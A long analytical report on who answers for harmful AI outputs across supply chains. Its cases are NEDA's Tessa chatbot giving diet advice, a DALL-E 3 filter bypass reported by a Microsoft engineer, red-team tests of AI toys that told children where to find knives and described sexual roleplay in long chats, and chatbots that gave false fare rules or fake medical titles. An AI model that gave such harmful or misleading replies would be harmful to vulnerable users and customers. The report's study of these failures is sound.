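NEDA's first explanations did not mention an upgrade. TheWrap's *Eating Disorder Chatbot Taken Down After Giving Weight Loss Advice* reports that Thompson blamed "bad actors" for tricking the chatbot, and NEDA told Cheddar News that someone had hacked it. Conason had asked the chatbot plain questions, which makes both explanations unlikely. Thompson also quoted Rauws as saying that Cass was still trying to determine how "a closed system" had delivered such content. When the *Wall Street Journal* asked Rauws whether Tessa had generative features, he did not say at first, but he confirmed about a week later that it did.

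| Question | Cass | NEDA | Researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who authorised the generative feature? | NEDA's contract covered it | Nobody told NEDA, which would have refused | They were no longer involved in development |
| Where did the snack advice of October 2022 come from? | The script, not generative AI | No public explanation | Their team did not write it |
| Did the generative feature cause an earlier incident in 2023? | Yes, and NEDA reported it | Thompson did not know of it | No public account |
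| Where did the weight-loss advice come from? | The generative feature | A change made without its knowledge | Probably a bug or a newly enabled feature |

The researchers' explanation in the last row comes from Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who helped lead the team. She reviewed Maxwell's conversation and suspected "ChatGPT-like functionality", according to KATC's *Chatbot intended to help people with eating disorders turns 'harmful'*.

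Cass and NEDA could both be telling the truth about the upgrade. If the contract let Cass upgrade its software without notice, Cass had permission, and NEDA may still not have known about the change. In his published answers, Rauws relies on the contract and does not say that Cass told NEDA about the feature. Chase had also told Gizmodo that Tessa "can't go off script". Someone who knew about the feature would probably not have said this, because anyone could disprove it by asking Tessa about dieting.

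But NEDA may have agreed to upgrades without realising what they could include. Thompson told TheWrap that the arrangement allowed "zero opportunity for generative programming". Cass probably broke the contract if it contains such a term, but NEDA has a much weaker complaint if the contract merely promises a chatbot and lets Cass improve the software. NEDA also had little commercial leverage, because it paid nothing for the service. A liability cap of one year's fees, as in the tutoring example, would have left it with no claim.

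The contract would not settle what either organisation owed to users. Cass chose to put an open-ended feature into a chatbot for people at risk of eating disorders. NEDA offered that chatbot under its own name and planned to rely on it more, even after receiving a complaint about food advice.

### What would have settled responsibility

A dated notice stating plainly that Tessa could now write its own replies would have shown whether NEDA knew about the change. A charity could not have learned from the words "systems upgrade" that its main safety layer had gone. If NEDA had received a clear notice and left the feature on, it would share responsibility for the result. The EU AI Act contains a related duty to tell new providers about failure modes.

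Version records would have helped identify the cause. Chan and colleagues had advised developers to track all changes and keep reviewing transcripts even after a program was final. A log that labelled each reply as scripted or generated, with the software version, would have let NEDA check the hacking theory before repeating it. It could also have shown who added the snack advice. At the researchers' earlier pace, reading all 25,000 messages from the holiday weekend would have taken about 10 to 13 hours.

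Testing the new version before release would probably have exposed the problem. Maxwell and Conason both got diet advice by asking about eating and weight, so an eating-disorder specialist with a short list of such questions could have found the problem in an afternoon. A new trial would have been needed only to support a claim that the upgraded chatbot still helped prevent eating disorders.

A right to refuse the update would have been useful only if Cass could leave the feature off for one customer. The researchers had been able to do something similar during development, when they disabled functions that Tessa had inherited from X2AI's wider system. One of these functions treated "I could change the subject" as a command to leave the exercise. When a customer refuses updates, the supplier must maintain more than one version and the customer may miss repairs. But installing every change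 at once can also be dangerous, as a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike later showed.

NEDA switched Tessa off quickly once it accepted that the screenshots were real. Rauws said Cass could fix reported flaws in less than an hour, but correcting one generated answer does not stop the system from writing a similar one for the next user. When the earlier complaints arrived, someone with the authority to suspend the chatbot needed to ask where the advice had come from. A named clinician at NEDA with that authority and access to the transcripts might have stopped the advice months earlier.

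### After the shutdown

NEDA and Cass apologised. Thompson said that Tessa would stay offline until NEDA and the researchers had revalidated all its content. The National Alliance for Eating Disorders, a separate charity, told the New York Times that its helpline had received calls from people who were very upset by their conversations with Tessa.

No court or regulator is known to have ruled on the advice. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 545* links to 46 reports and lists no legal outcome. The helpline workers' union filed a charge with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the US agency for labour disputes, but it concerned layoffs and bargaining. An individual filed another over discipline. The NLRB approved the withdrawal of both on 31 May 2023, according to its *NEDA* (2023) and a second NLRB case page. Neither charge required Cass or NEDA to show who had approved the generative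 feature.

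## Microsoft's image generator: a hazard report passed between two companies

NEDA knew where to send complaints about Tessa because Cass ran the whole chatbot. It was less obvious who should receive a warning about Microsoft's image generator, which used OpenAI's DALL-E 3 model. In December 2023 Shane Jones, an engineer at Microsoft, reported a flaw in the model, and Microsoft told him to take it to OpenAI. Over the next three months he also wrote to members of Congress, Microsoft's board and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency.

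### Two sets of safeguards

The product is free and turns a typed description into a picture. Microsoft launched it in March 2023 as Bing Image Creator, switched it to OpenAI's DALL-E 3 that autumn and later renamed it Copilot Designer. According to Microsoft's *DALL-E 3 now available in Bing Chat and Bing.com/create, for free!*, users had made more than a billion images before the switch. OpenAI also offered DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT and to outside developers. Each company described some safeguards as its own.

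| Stage | OpenAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Removed the most explicit images from the training data | None described |
| Request | ChatGPT's refusals, text classifiers, lists of blocked words, rewriting of prompts | "Guardrails and filters" |
| Finished image | Classifiers that can block a picture | A moderation system that removes harmful pictures |
| Labelling | None described | An invisible watermark |

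OpenAI's list comes from its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which also warns that ChatGPT and the developers' version had different safeguards in some cases and could give different results. A customer that bought DALL-E 3 therefore did not necessarily get ChatGPT's protections.

In October 2023, users of the forum 4chan were making antisemitic pictures with Microsoft's tool. Bellingcat's *The Folly of DALL-E* (2023) quotes OpenAI's response that "Microsoft implements their own safety mitigations for DALL·E 3". Microsoft told Bellingcat that it was adding guardrails and filters. So two months before Jones's report, both companies were treating the filters on this product as Microsoft's job. Neither statement shows whether the tool also used any of OpenAI's filters.

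OpenAI also relied on a Microsoft image-scoring service to find mislabelled examples when training its classifier for sexual images. In one test, this cut the classifier's false alarms from 16.9% to 9.6%. OpenAI found the service's yes-or-no results unreliable for this purpose, so it had people check 1,024 images and chose its own threshold for the scores.

### From an internal report to the FTC

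Jones did not work on the image generator and tested it in his spare time. On 1 December 2023 he told his managers that he had found a way around some of DALL-E 3's safeguards, and they told him to file a report in Microsoft's internal security-incident system. He received a reply the same day saying that the security team monitored Microsoft's network and user accounts, that the flaw did not seem to affect either, and that he should submit his feedback on OpenAI's website. It ended, "I am proceeding with case closure," according to the text Jones supplied for GeekWire's *Microsoft AI engineer says company thwarted attempt to expose DALL-E 3 safety*.

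Jones sent the details to OpenAI on 9 December and says he heard nothing back. On 14 December he published a letter on LinkedIn urging OpenAI's board to suspend DALL-E 3. Microsoft had an observer on that board, so he told his managers about the letter. By his account, his manager soon called to say that Microsoft's legal department demanded that he delete it and would explain why by email. Jones deleted the letter and says he never received the explanation.

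On 30 January 2024 Jones wrote to two senators, a congressman and the attorney general of Washington state. The week before, the news site 404 Media had reported on fake explicit images of the singer Taylor Swift and linked them to an online group that used Microsoft's Designer among other tools. Jones called this the kind of abuse he had warned about. Microsoft said it had strengthened its safeguards out of caution, though the origin of the images was unclear. Nobody has publicly connected the images to the technique Jones reported.

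Jones's fullest account is *Microsoft Governance and Responsible AI Concerns* (2024), his 6 March letter to a committee of Microsoft's board. He asked for three independent inquiries, into whether the legal department had interfered with OpenAI's board by making him delete an earlier letter, why managers kept marketing a product with known risks, and whether Microsoft could handle reports about AI. On the same day he asked the FTC to help warn parents and teachers. He told the agency that Microsoft had refused to withdraw Copilot Designer, add warnings or change its Android rating from "E for Everyone" to "Mature 17+".

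Jones wrote that messages to Microsoft's Office of Responsible AI went to five employees, with no tracking number or promised response time. He alleged that a senior leader for Copilot Designer had told him the office did not forward reports about the product to the team that built it. According to Engadget's *Microsoft engineer who raised concerns about Copilot image creator pens letter*, he also told CNBC that the team received more than 1,000 complaints a day and had too few people to investigate them.

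Microsoft answered that it had "robust internal reporting channels" and had recommended that Jones use them. If Jones quoted the 1 December reply accurately, he had used one of those channels on the first day.

### The dispute over the bypass

Jones wrote in December that the flaw let him create disturbing, violent images and that it was still open that morning. Microsoft said in January that it had investigated and that the techniques he shared "did not bypass our safety filters" in any of its image products. OpenAI said that it investigated as soon as it received his report and found that the technique did not bypass its systems either.

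The technique is not public, and no outsider has published a test of it. The accounts may conflict less than they seem to. Jones claimed to have bypassed "some of the content filtering safeguards", and a request can pass the first filter while a later one still blocks the worst pictures. Either company could also have adjusted its filters before running its test, or decided that the pictures he obtained were within its rules.

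Microsoft later added that the report "concerned an OpenAI product" and that one of its senior product leaders had shared it with OpenAI. Jones's LinkedIn letter gives the first claim some support, because it places the vulnerability in "OpenAI's deployment of the DALL·E 3 model". Microsoft's statement in GeekWire gives no date for the second, so the leader could have shared the report in December or only after the LinkedIn letter.

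### Harmful pictures from harmless requests

By March, Jones was mainly complaining that Copilot Designer produced troubling images even when users were not trying to defeat its filters. He wrote that the prompt "car accident" produced an image of a woman in her underwear kneeling in front of the car. He sent the board committee an archive of more than 200 troubling images. Engadget reported that CNBC recreated almost all the scenarios he described using the standard version of the product. This problem is therefore much better established than the bypass, and the companies' January denials do not address it.

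A filter on prompts is little use here because the prompts contain nothing objectionable. Protection has to come from the model itself, software that rewrites the prompt, or a check on the finished picture.

OpenAI knew about the tendency before release. According to its system card, an early version of DALL-E 3 occasionally sexualised people, especially women, in response to innocent prompts. OpenAI responded by making the system regenerate any image its classifier detected as sexual, using the classifier to steer the new image away from such content. On a set of prompts chosen to provoke the problem, the rate fell to 0.7% in the launch version.

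Jones quoted the card's description of the early version as proof that the problem was known and unsolved, but he left out the 0.7% figure. He and OpenAI could both be right if Copilot Designer lacked the second attempt or applied it less strictly. Ordinary prompts should also cause fewer failures than prompts chosen to cause them. But even a tiny rate matters at Microsoft's scale, because one bad picture in 100,000 would mean 10,000 bad pictures in a billion.

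### Which company could fix what

Only OpenAI could retrain DALL-E 3 or change its training data, and Jones thought the model probably needed retraining. Such a fix would have taken time but would have reached every product that used the model. Microsoft could act only for its own users, but it could quickly change Copilot Designer's filters, warnings or age rating, or take the tool offline. Jones pointed out that Google had just suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to generate pictures of people after complaints about offensive results.

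Each company could probably have blocked the bypass technique in its own product once it had the details, but only OpenAI could limit what the model would generate when a filter failed.

Microsoft had more control over how its image generator handled harmless requests than the phrase "an OpenAI product" suggests. *Microsoft whistleblower sounds alarm on offensive, harmful imagery* (O'Brien, 2024) reports that Jones told the Associated Press that the "core issue" was OpenAI's model, but that ChatGPT's safeguards already dealt with many of the problems. If the same model behaved better inside ChatGPT, Microsoft did not have to wait for a new model. But it might have had to build its own equivalent of ChatGPT's prompt rewriting, which is more work than adjusting a filter.

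It therefore made sense to send Jones's first report to OpenAI, but not for Microsoft to close its own case the same day, because nobody had yet checked whether the flaw affected Microsoft's product, which was built on the same model.

### What changed afterwards

Two days after the March letters, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts, including "pro choice", "pro life" and "four twenty" (slang for cannabis). The tool also refused to draw children playing assassins with rifles, and it warned users that repeated violations could lead to suspension. It still produced violent car crashes and Disney characters, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft makes changes to its AI image generator* (2024). Microsoft attributed the changes to its continuous monitoring.

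These blocks confirm that Microsoft could change the product's behaviour without a new model from OpenAI. They were also crude, because they would refuse someone designing a poster for an abortion-rights march but still allow any untested phrase that triggered the same tendency.

AIWI, a group that supports whistleblowers, reports in its case study *Shane Jones* that Microsoft never withdrew Copilot Designer and that Jones kept his job. OpenAI eventually met with him and later publicly thanked him for reporting a different flaw. The FTC confirmed receiving his letter but declined to comment further. AIWI found no public information on whether the agency or Microsoft's board acted on any of his requests.

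### Reporting a flaw that affects several companies

Microsoft has since changed its policy on other companies' code. Under Microsoft's *Evolving our approach to coordinated security research* (2025), anyone who finds a critical vulnerability that directly affects its online services can earn a reward, even if the code belongs to a third party. Microsoft also promises to do "whatever it takes" to fix the problem. The change has brought in more than 300 additional reports, according to ITPro's *Microsoft forks out record-breaking sums with expanded bug bounty program*. A report like Jones's first one would be more likely to stay open today if he could show a critical effect on a Microsoft service. But the policy covers security vulnerabilities, which do not include sexualised pictures of car accidents.

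OpenAI now also pays for some safety reports. Its *Safety Bug Bounty* excludes ways of bypassing content rules that have no demonstrable safety or abuse impact. OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A bias throughout a model would probably not meet the second condition, because fixing it may require retraining the model.

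Such limits are common. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI companies. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the companies, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Policies mentioned harmful or insecure output 22 times, accepting such reports 10 times and excluding them 12 times. Companies' stated reasons for exclusions included that a fault could not be reproduced consistently or could not be fixed directly.

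Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and consulted 49 experts. They found little evidence that AI developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. The person who finds a flaw must usually report it to each company separately, on forms that ask for different things. Developers said they needed to know the model's version and the product in which the reporter had used it, but most forms ask only for the model's name. In the case of Copilot Designer, OpenAI could not have worked out whose filters had failed from the name "DALL-E 3" alone.

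FLARE-AI, the researchers' attempt at a remedy, is a form with six required fields that can send one report to several developers, security agencies and incident databases. The reporter chooses who receives it. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) proposes coordination centres where a company could subscribe to a label, such as a model's name, and receive every report that carries it. Under such a scheme, Microsoft could have subscribed to "DALL-E 3" and learned of flaws that outsiders had reported only to OpenAI. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that collecting reports of unrepaired flaws in one place creates a target for attackers, which is one reason FLARE-AI does not store reports centrally.

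Better delivery of his report would have helped Jones little, because both companies had it within nine days. Neither company had a person who was required to investigate it and answer him. FLARE-AI is voluntary, unlike the EU AI Act's information duties between suppliers, and a company that receives a report through it can still decide that someone else is responsible for the flaw.

Jones knew which model to name because Microsoft advertised it. Piao and colleagues recommend that companies selling AI applications either forward reports to the model maker or disclose whose model they use. In the tutoring example, a parent who saw a harmful reply would not know the name of the model or the self-harm filter, so only the school-software firm could forward the report.

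## AI toys: how child safety is split between model makers and toy makers

A talking AI toy records a child's speech and sends it over the internet to a language model, which writes a reply for the toy to speak. Toy companies usually rent the model, so a parent who hears the toy say something alarming may not know whose model wrote it. The model maker often bars young children from its own chatbot, and it relies on the toy company to make the toy suitable for children as young as three. Much of the public evidence on how well this works comes from a consumer group, the US Public Interest Research Group (PIRG) Education Fund.

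### The tests of November 2025

Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025), in *Trouble in Toyland 2025*, describe PIRG's tests of toys that cost less than $200 each. PIRG bought four.

| Toy and maker | Form and price | Advertised age | What the maker or seller disclosed about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumma, FoloToy | Teddy bear, $99 | None given | OpenAI's GPT-4o by default; the owner could pick others |
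| Grok, Curio | Stuffed rocket, $99 | 3 to 12 | OpenAI and Perplexity appear in the privacy policy |
| Miko 3, Miko | Wheeled robot with a screen, $199 | 5 to 10 | Nothing on the box or product page |
| Robot MINI, sold by Little Learners | Plastic robot, $97 | None given | "ChatGPT" |

Curio's Grok is unrelated to xAI's model of the same name. Robot MINI could not stay online long enough to be tested, which left three toys.

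Researchers asked each toy where to find guns, knives, matches, pills and plastic bags, and raised sex, drugs and violence. They asked these questions at the start of a conversation and again in conversations of ten minutes to an hour. They set the user's age to five on Grok and Miko 3, but Kumma had no age setting. No children took part. The toys sometimes gave different answers to the same question, and PIRG published sample answers rather than failure rates, so the tests show what the toys could say but not how often a child would hear it.

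When Kumma ran on GPT-4o, it told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags, and sometimes advised them to ask an adult. When they switched the toy to a model from the French company Mistral, it explained how to light a match in four steps and then warned against playing with matches alone. Miko 3 also told them where they might find matches and plastic bags. A third toy, Grok, refused to answer most of these questions.

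In short conversations about sex, drugs or violence, all three toys tended to change the subject or suggest asking an adult. Kumma became much less careful in long ones. After some talk about *Peppa Pig* and innocent ideas for a date, a researcher mentioned "kink". The bear explained the term, listed varieties and asked which sounded the most fun. In other exchanges of up to an hour, it brought up and described sexual roleplay between teachers and students and between parents and children. Murray and colleagues accepted that a child is unlikely to ask their questions, but they were more worried that Kumma could respond to one unsuitable word by adding worse material of its own.

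OpenAI had already acknowledged this weakness, warning in August 2025 that its safeguards can be less reliable in long exchanges because "parts of the model's safety training may degrade". But longer conversations are also more likely to include a harmful reply simply because they contain more replies. If each reply had a one in 500 chance of being harmful at any point in a conversation, testers would find a harmful reply in about 1% of five-reply conversations and 18% of 100-reply conversations. PIRG asked the same question early and late, which helps to separate the two effects. With so few conversations, though, it is hard to say how much of Kumma's decline came from weakening safeguards.

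The other two toys performed better. Miko 3 seemed to treat nearly every prompt as the start of a new conversation, so a subject had little chance to escalate. Grok talked readily about Norse warriors but would not discuss their weapons, even deep into the game. Grok's maker, Curio, also lists OpenAI as a supplier, which suggests that a toy company's own design can make a large difference. PIRG could not confirm this because it could not find out which models Grok used.

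### Suspension, audit and return

OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report for violating its policies. FoloToy at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then told PIRG it had paused sales of all its products for a company-wide safety audit, according to Futurism. But when AFP checked FoloToy's website soon afterwards, Kumma was still on sale for $99. The site now listed the bear's chatbot as one from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

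Combs (2025) reports that FoloToy made changes to the bear after the audit. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reports that when PIRG tested Kumma again in December, the bear no longer explained how to light matches or discussed kinks. A retest of known faults cannot rule out others, but it shows that the worst known ones could be fixed in about a month.

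News coverage tended to merge two failures of Kumma, FoloToy's AI bear. OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025), for example, links OpenAI's suspension of FoloToy to advice on finding and lighting matches. GPT-4o did tell the researchers where matches might be, but Kumma was running on Mistral's model when it explained how to light them, so OpenAI could not have seen or prevented that reply. FoloToy offered its customers several models, so it needed instructions and filters that worked with all of them.

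In March 2026 PIRG noticed that FoloToy was advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* lists some possible explanations. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened a new account under another name, or used one of the models that OpenAI lets anyone download, though "GPT-5.1" would then have been the wrong label. OpenAI did not clarify which explanation was correct.

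FoloToy could also have reached GPT-5.1 through an intermediary. The supply-chain map by Cen, Gailmard and colleagues shows ByteDance using OpenAI's models through a licence from Microsoft, and Kumma had moved to a ByteDance platform. Nobody has reported that this happened. But a developer that loses its account with a model maker may still be able to buy access to the same model from a reseller, and the model maker may then see only the reseller's name.

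OpenAI could suspend FoloToy's account quickly, without a court or regulator. The suspension also gave FoloToy a reason to take PIRG's findings seriously, although bad publicity alone might have done that. But suspending an account does not remove the harmful product. FoloToy could connect its Kumma bear to another company's model within days, and the toy already had a menu for choosing one. If the new model had been worse, the suspension would have left children less safe.

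### What model makers ask of toy companies

OpenAI, Meta and xAI set a minimum age of 13 for their own chatbots, and Anthropic sets it at 18, according to Landymore. The rules are different for developers, the companies that pay to build products on the models. OpenAI allows them to make toys for younger children. Its usage policies require developers to "keep minors safe" and not to expose them to age-inappropriate sexual, violent or self-harm content. OpenAI also told PIRG that children under 13 may not use its services. This is consistent with allowing toys for younger children only if the toy company counts as the user and the child does not.

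Google's written policy is stricter. It forbids developers from using its models in products meant for minors, but PIRG found that the sellers of at least five toys claimed to use its Gemini models.

PIRG's March 2026 report, *Not for Kids. Found in Toys*, looked at how model makers apply such rules. It found more than two dozen toys advertised online as running on leading AI models, according to the NBC News story *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*. Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* reports that more than 20 involved OpenAI's models. These figures count sellers' claims, so they may include toys that don't use the advertised model and miss toys that use one without naming it.

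PIRG also signed up as a developer with five companies. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what PIRG planned to build and whether it was for minors. This evidently did not prevent PIRG from building a chatbot that imitated a toy bear on Anthropic's platform, as it also did on Google's and OpenAI's, in less than 15 minutes each. Asking will not stop a developer who lies, but it does create a list of developers who say they are building for children, and a false answer would be a simple ground for suspension.

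There is a reasonable case for leaving most child-safety work to the toy company, which knows how old its customers are, writes the toy's instructions and chooses any extra filters. Rules suited to a toy bear for three-year-olds would make a model much less useful to novelists or doctors. OpenAI also supplies developers with tools for detecting harmful content, but Murray and colleagues could not establish whether toy companies were required to use those tools or whether they used them.

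R.J. Cross, who co-wrote both reports, objects that model makers with no child-safe chatbot of their own let anyone with a credit card use the same technology to build a chatbot for children. She says they are leaving child safety to "unvetted third parties and walking away". That fairly describes sign-up at four of the five companies, but it is less fair to OpenAI's later conduct, because OpenAI suspended FoloToy. Still, a model maker that knows its safeguards weaken in long conversations could require every children's product to limit chat length or run a separate filter on each reply.

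Families have little information for comparing toys. In January 2026 the child-advocacy group Fairplay (2026) circulated a letter complaining that toy makers do not explain clearly which models and safeguards they use. Curio mentions OpenAI only in its privacy policy, and PIRG found no privacy terms for Kumma. A parent who doesn't know which model a toy uses cannot look up the minimum age for using it.

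### Who could have caught Kumma's failures

In response to the March report, OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer, that it acts against those who break them, and that it runs classifiers to help ensure nobody uses its services to harm minors. There is no public evidence that these classifiers flagged Kumma. When PIRG asked OpenAI about children's products before publishing its 2025 report, OpenAI cited its policies, tools and monitoring. OpenAI suspended FoloToy only after that report came out.

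If FoloToy connected to OpenAI directly, as the suspension implies, the text of Kumma's GPT-4o conversations passed through OpenAI's systems, where a classifier could have scored it for sexual content. But an explanation of kink may be acceptable in a product for adults, and the score would not show whether the listener was a child. OpenAI therefore needed to know that the account belonged to a toy company. It could have asked at sign-up, or searched the web for toys that advertised its models. Kumma's product page named GPT-4o. OpenAI could then have used a much lower threshold for flagging FoloToy's traffic and had a person read what was flagged.

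FoloToy was in a better position to act than OpenAI and could have done so earlier. It knew it was selling a teddy bear, it had chosen the models on offer, and it could talk to the bear before shipping it. PIRG advises parents to test a toy for at least an hour, since 15 minutes may not reveal a weakness. One employee who spent a day testing the bear with each model would probably have found what PIRG found. However, unlike some competitors, FoloToy did not claim on its website to have strong safeguards.

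Parents could do very little to monitor these toys. Curio gave them full transcripts of their child's conversations, but FoloToy gave them no information about how a child used Kumma, despite advertising a monitoring dashboard. None of the toys alerted a parent when a worrying subject came up. Complaints are also a poor way to detect problems, because a young child may not realise that a reply was unsuitable. Macy's had received no complaints about the AI toys it withdrew from sale in November 2026, according to TechSpot's *New York just banned talking toys that run on AI chatbots* (2026).

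Shops can refuse to stock a toy until somebody has tested it, but until recently they mostly acted after toys were already on sale. In 2026, Amazon, Target, Walmart and Macy's removed a plush cat marketed to children as young as three after NBC News told them it had described firing squads and massacres. *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store* (Ulanoff, 2026) reports that Amazon went further in December, pulling many AI toys and introducing safety checks for new ones. A large retailer may be able to enforce safety checks more effectively than a model maker, because a toy maker cannot get a toy back on the shelf by changing the model.

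### Later tests of other toys

The fix to Kumma did not carry over to competing toys. In January 2026, Common Sense Media's *AI Toys* rated the overall risk of such toys "unacceptable" after tests of Grem, Bondu and Miko 3. It judged 27% of the toys' outputs unsuitable for children. That figure depends on the questions the testers chose, so the share in ordinary play may differ.

PIRG tested seven more chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Two of them, a panda from GoLabs and a rabbit from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and suggested where in a home to look for hazardous items, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The panda listed ten places to look for knives and explained how to light a match. Both toys' filters became less reliable as the conversation went on. PIRG had reported the same kind of failure in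 Kumma a year earlier, so a toy company could have tried PIRG's questions on its own product before selling it.

### Bans on toys and duties on operators

In March 2026 the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026) published a letter objecting that large language models, and OpenAI's in particular, were never designed for children. The letter also questioned why OpenAI, which advises that ChatGPT is not meant for children under 13, had agreed to work with the toy company Mattel.

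California then banned toys that include a "companion chatbot" from 1 January 2027 until 1 January 2031. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the ban, SB 867, on 10 September 2026, and GovBuddy's *SB 867* (2026) reproduces the final text. Nobody may make, sell or exchange such a toy, keep one in order to sell it, or offer one to a retailer. The law defines a toy as a physical product designed, marketed or manufactured for play by children under 16. An earlier version covered those under 18. Anyone who breaks the ban faces civil liability.

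SB 867 applies to toy companies and shops, but probably not to model makers, because a company that only rents out a model online does not make or sell toys. The law lets families keep the toys they already own, but does not require anyone to maintain the filters in them.

The definition of a companion chatbot may cause disputes. It covers systems that give human-like replies and can meet a user's social needs, including by being able to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". Kumma seems clearly covered, since it introduced itself as the user's "best AI friend". Miko 3's maker also advertised it as a best friend, but in PIRG's tests it retained almost nothing from one prompt to the next. A toy company might argue that a toy with so little memory falls outside the ban. If that argument succeeded, companies would have a reason to limit their toys' memory. That design seems to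 have made Miko 3 safer in long conversations, but a toy with little memory could still tell a five-year-old where to find matches.

New York followed with a five-year ban on AI chatbot toys. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 24 November 2026 (King, *New York bans AI chatbot toys*, 2026). It takes effect in February 2027 and covers manufacture, distribution and sale. The state attorney general enforces it, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day for each violation (Bot Mutiny, *New York Bans AI Chatbot Toys for Five Years*, 2026).

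Hinduja (2026), in *Banning AI Toys for Four Years Won't Make Kids Safer*, argues that a sales ban was the wrong remedy for California to choose. He says researchers know very little about how children use these toys and may know no more in 2031 if sales are banned. He also cites Kumma as evidence that outside scrutiny works, because publicity led FoloToy to withdraw the bear and audit it. His point about research is a good one, since studying ordinary family use requires toys that families can buy. The Kumma example is weaker than when he wrote in August, because PIRG's November tests found similar faults in other companies' toys. This suggests that publicity leads companies to fix one product at a time. Compulsory testing before sale would address both concerns, provided the tests included long conversations and companies repeated them whenever they changed the model.

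Other new laws regulate the chatbot service rather than the toy. SB 1119, which Newsom also signed in September, places duties on operators. The companion-chatbot law that SB 867 amends defines an operator as whoever makes a companion-chatbot platform available to a user in California. Operators must already make it clear that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person could be misled, and must tell users they know to be minors that they are interacting with AI. A toy company that runs its own app and servers would normally be an operator. The model maker that supplies the company probably would not be, unless a court decided that renting out the model amounts to making the platform available.

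The child-protection bills that Newsom signed on 10 September also limit chatbot sessions, according to Lecher (2026) in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. These limits address the conditions in which Kumma failed worst. Yanes (2026) reports in *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* that New York passed a separate law in October requiring companies to block harmful chatbot features for users under 18, including pretending to be a friend.

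These state laws mostly aim to prevent harm. PIRG's researchers were adults and nobody was hurt, so the Kumma case did not test who would have to compensate a child burned by a match. In Europe, the answer would depend on product liability law. In the United States, it would depend on whether a court let the family sue the toy company's suppliers.

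## Air Canada and a German clinic: courts hold deployers to their chatbots' words

A customer misled by a business's chatbot may not need to find the chatbot's supplier if the business itself is liable. A Canadian tribunal and a German court have each held a business liable for false information from the chatbot on its website. Both businesses denied responsibility for their chatbots' answers, and the German one also pointed out that an outside firm had built its chatbot.

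### A bereavement fare in British Columbia

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to an Air Canada page with a rule that travellers could not apply after their trip.

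Moffatt booked full-price flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and applied for a partial refund on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still did not pay.

Moffatt then brought a claim to the Civil Resolution Tribunal without a lawyer. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), adjudicator Christopher Rivers treated it as a claim for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

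| What the customer must prove | What Rivers found |
|---|---|
| The business owed the customer a duty of care | Air Canada was selling a service to Moffatt |
| Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading | The chatbot contradicted the airline's own policy page |
| It made the statement negligently | Air Canada did not take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate |
| The customer reasonably relied on the statement | Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the website less than another |
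| The reliance caused a loss | Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute for the full fare |

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Rivers thought this amounted to calling the chatbot "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions". He answered that the chatbot was just part of the airline's website. Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the correct rule on the linked page. Rivers saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a website against another.

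He ordered the airline to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars: $650.88 in damages, $36.14 in interest and $125 in tribunal fees. The damages were meant to cover the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the flights would have cost at the bereavement fare. (The decision contains two addition errors of $10 each, both in Air Canada's favour. The amounts it lists should give damages of $670.88.)

The ruling has little formal authority. The tribunal is British Columbia's equivalent of Ontario's Small Claims Court, according to Law360 Canada's *Air Canada’s Chatbot case*, and its decisions do not bind other courts. Rivers decided the case on written submissions. Air Canada gave him no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the decision does not show who built it or whether it used generative AI. The conversation took place almost three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

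### The doctors' chatbot in Hamm

Aesthetify, a company in Recklinghausen, Germany, offers minor cosmetic treatments. According to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026), its two managing directors are doctors who call themselves Dr. Rick and Dr. Nick and have their own reality show. Neither is a *Facharzt* (medical specialist) in plastic and aesthetic surgery, a title German doctors earn through recognised further training and an examination.

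On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on Aesthetify's website answered three questions about the doctors' qualifications. It described them first as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in "aesthetic medicine" and finally in "aesthetic treatments". The last two titles do not exist. After each answer the chatbot offered to book an appointment.

A week later a consumer association, Verbraucherzentrale NRW, sent the company a formal warning. Aesthetify immediately had the chatbot switched off and then changed. The changes were a new instruction to reply neutrally to questions containing the word *Facharzt* and a filter that removed the word from the chatbot's replies. Aesthetify admitted that the answers were false, but it would not pay the association's €260 in costs or sign a binding promise not to repeat the answers, so the association sued.

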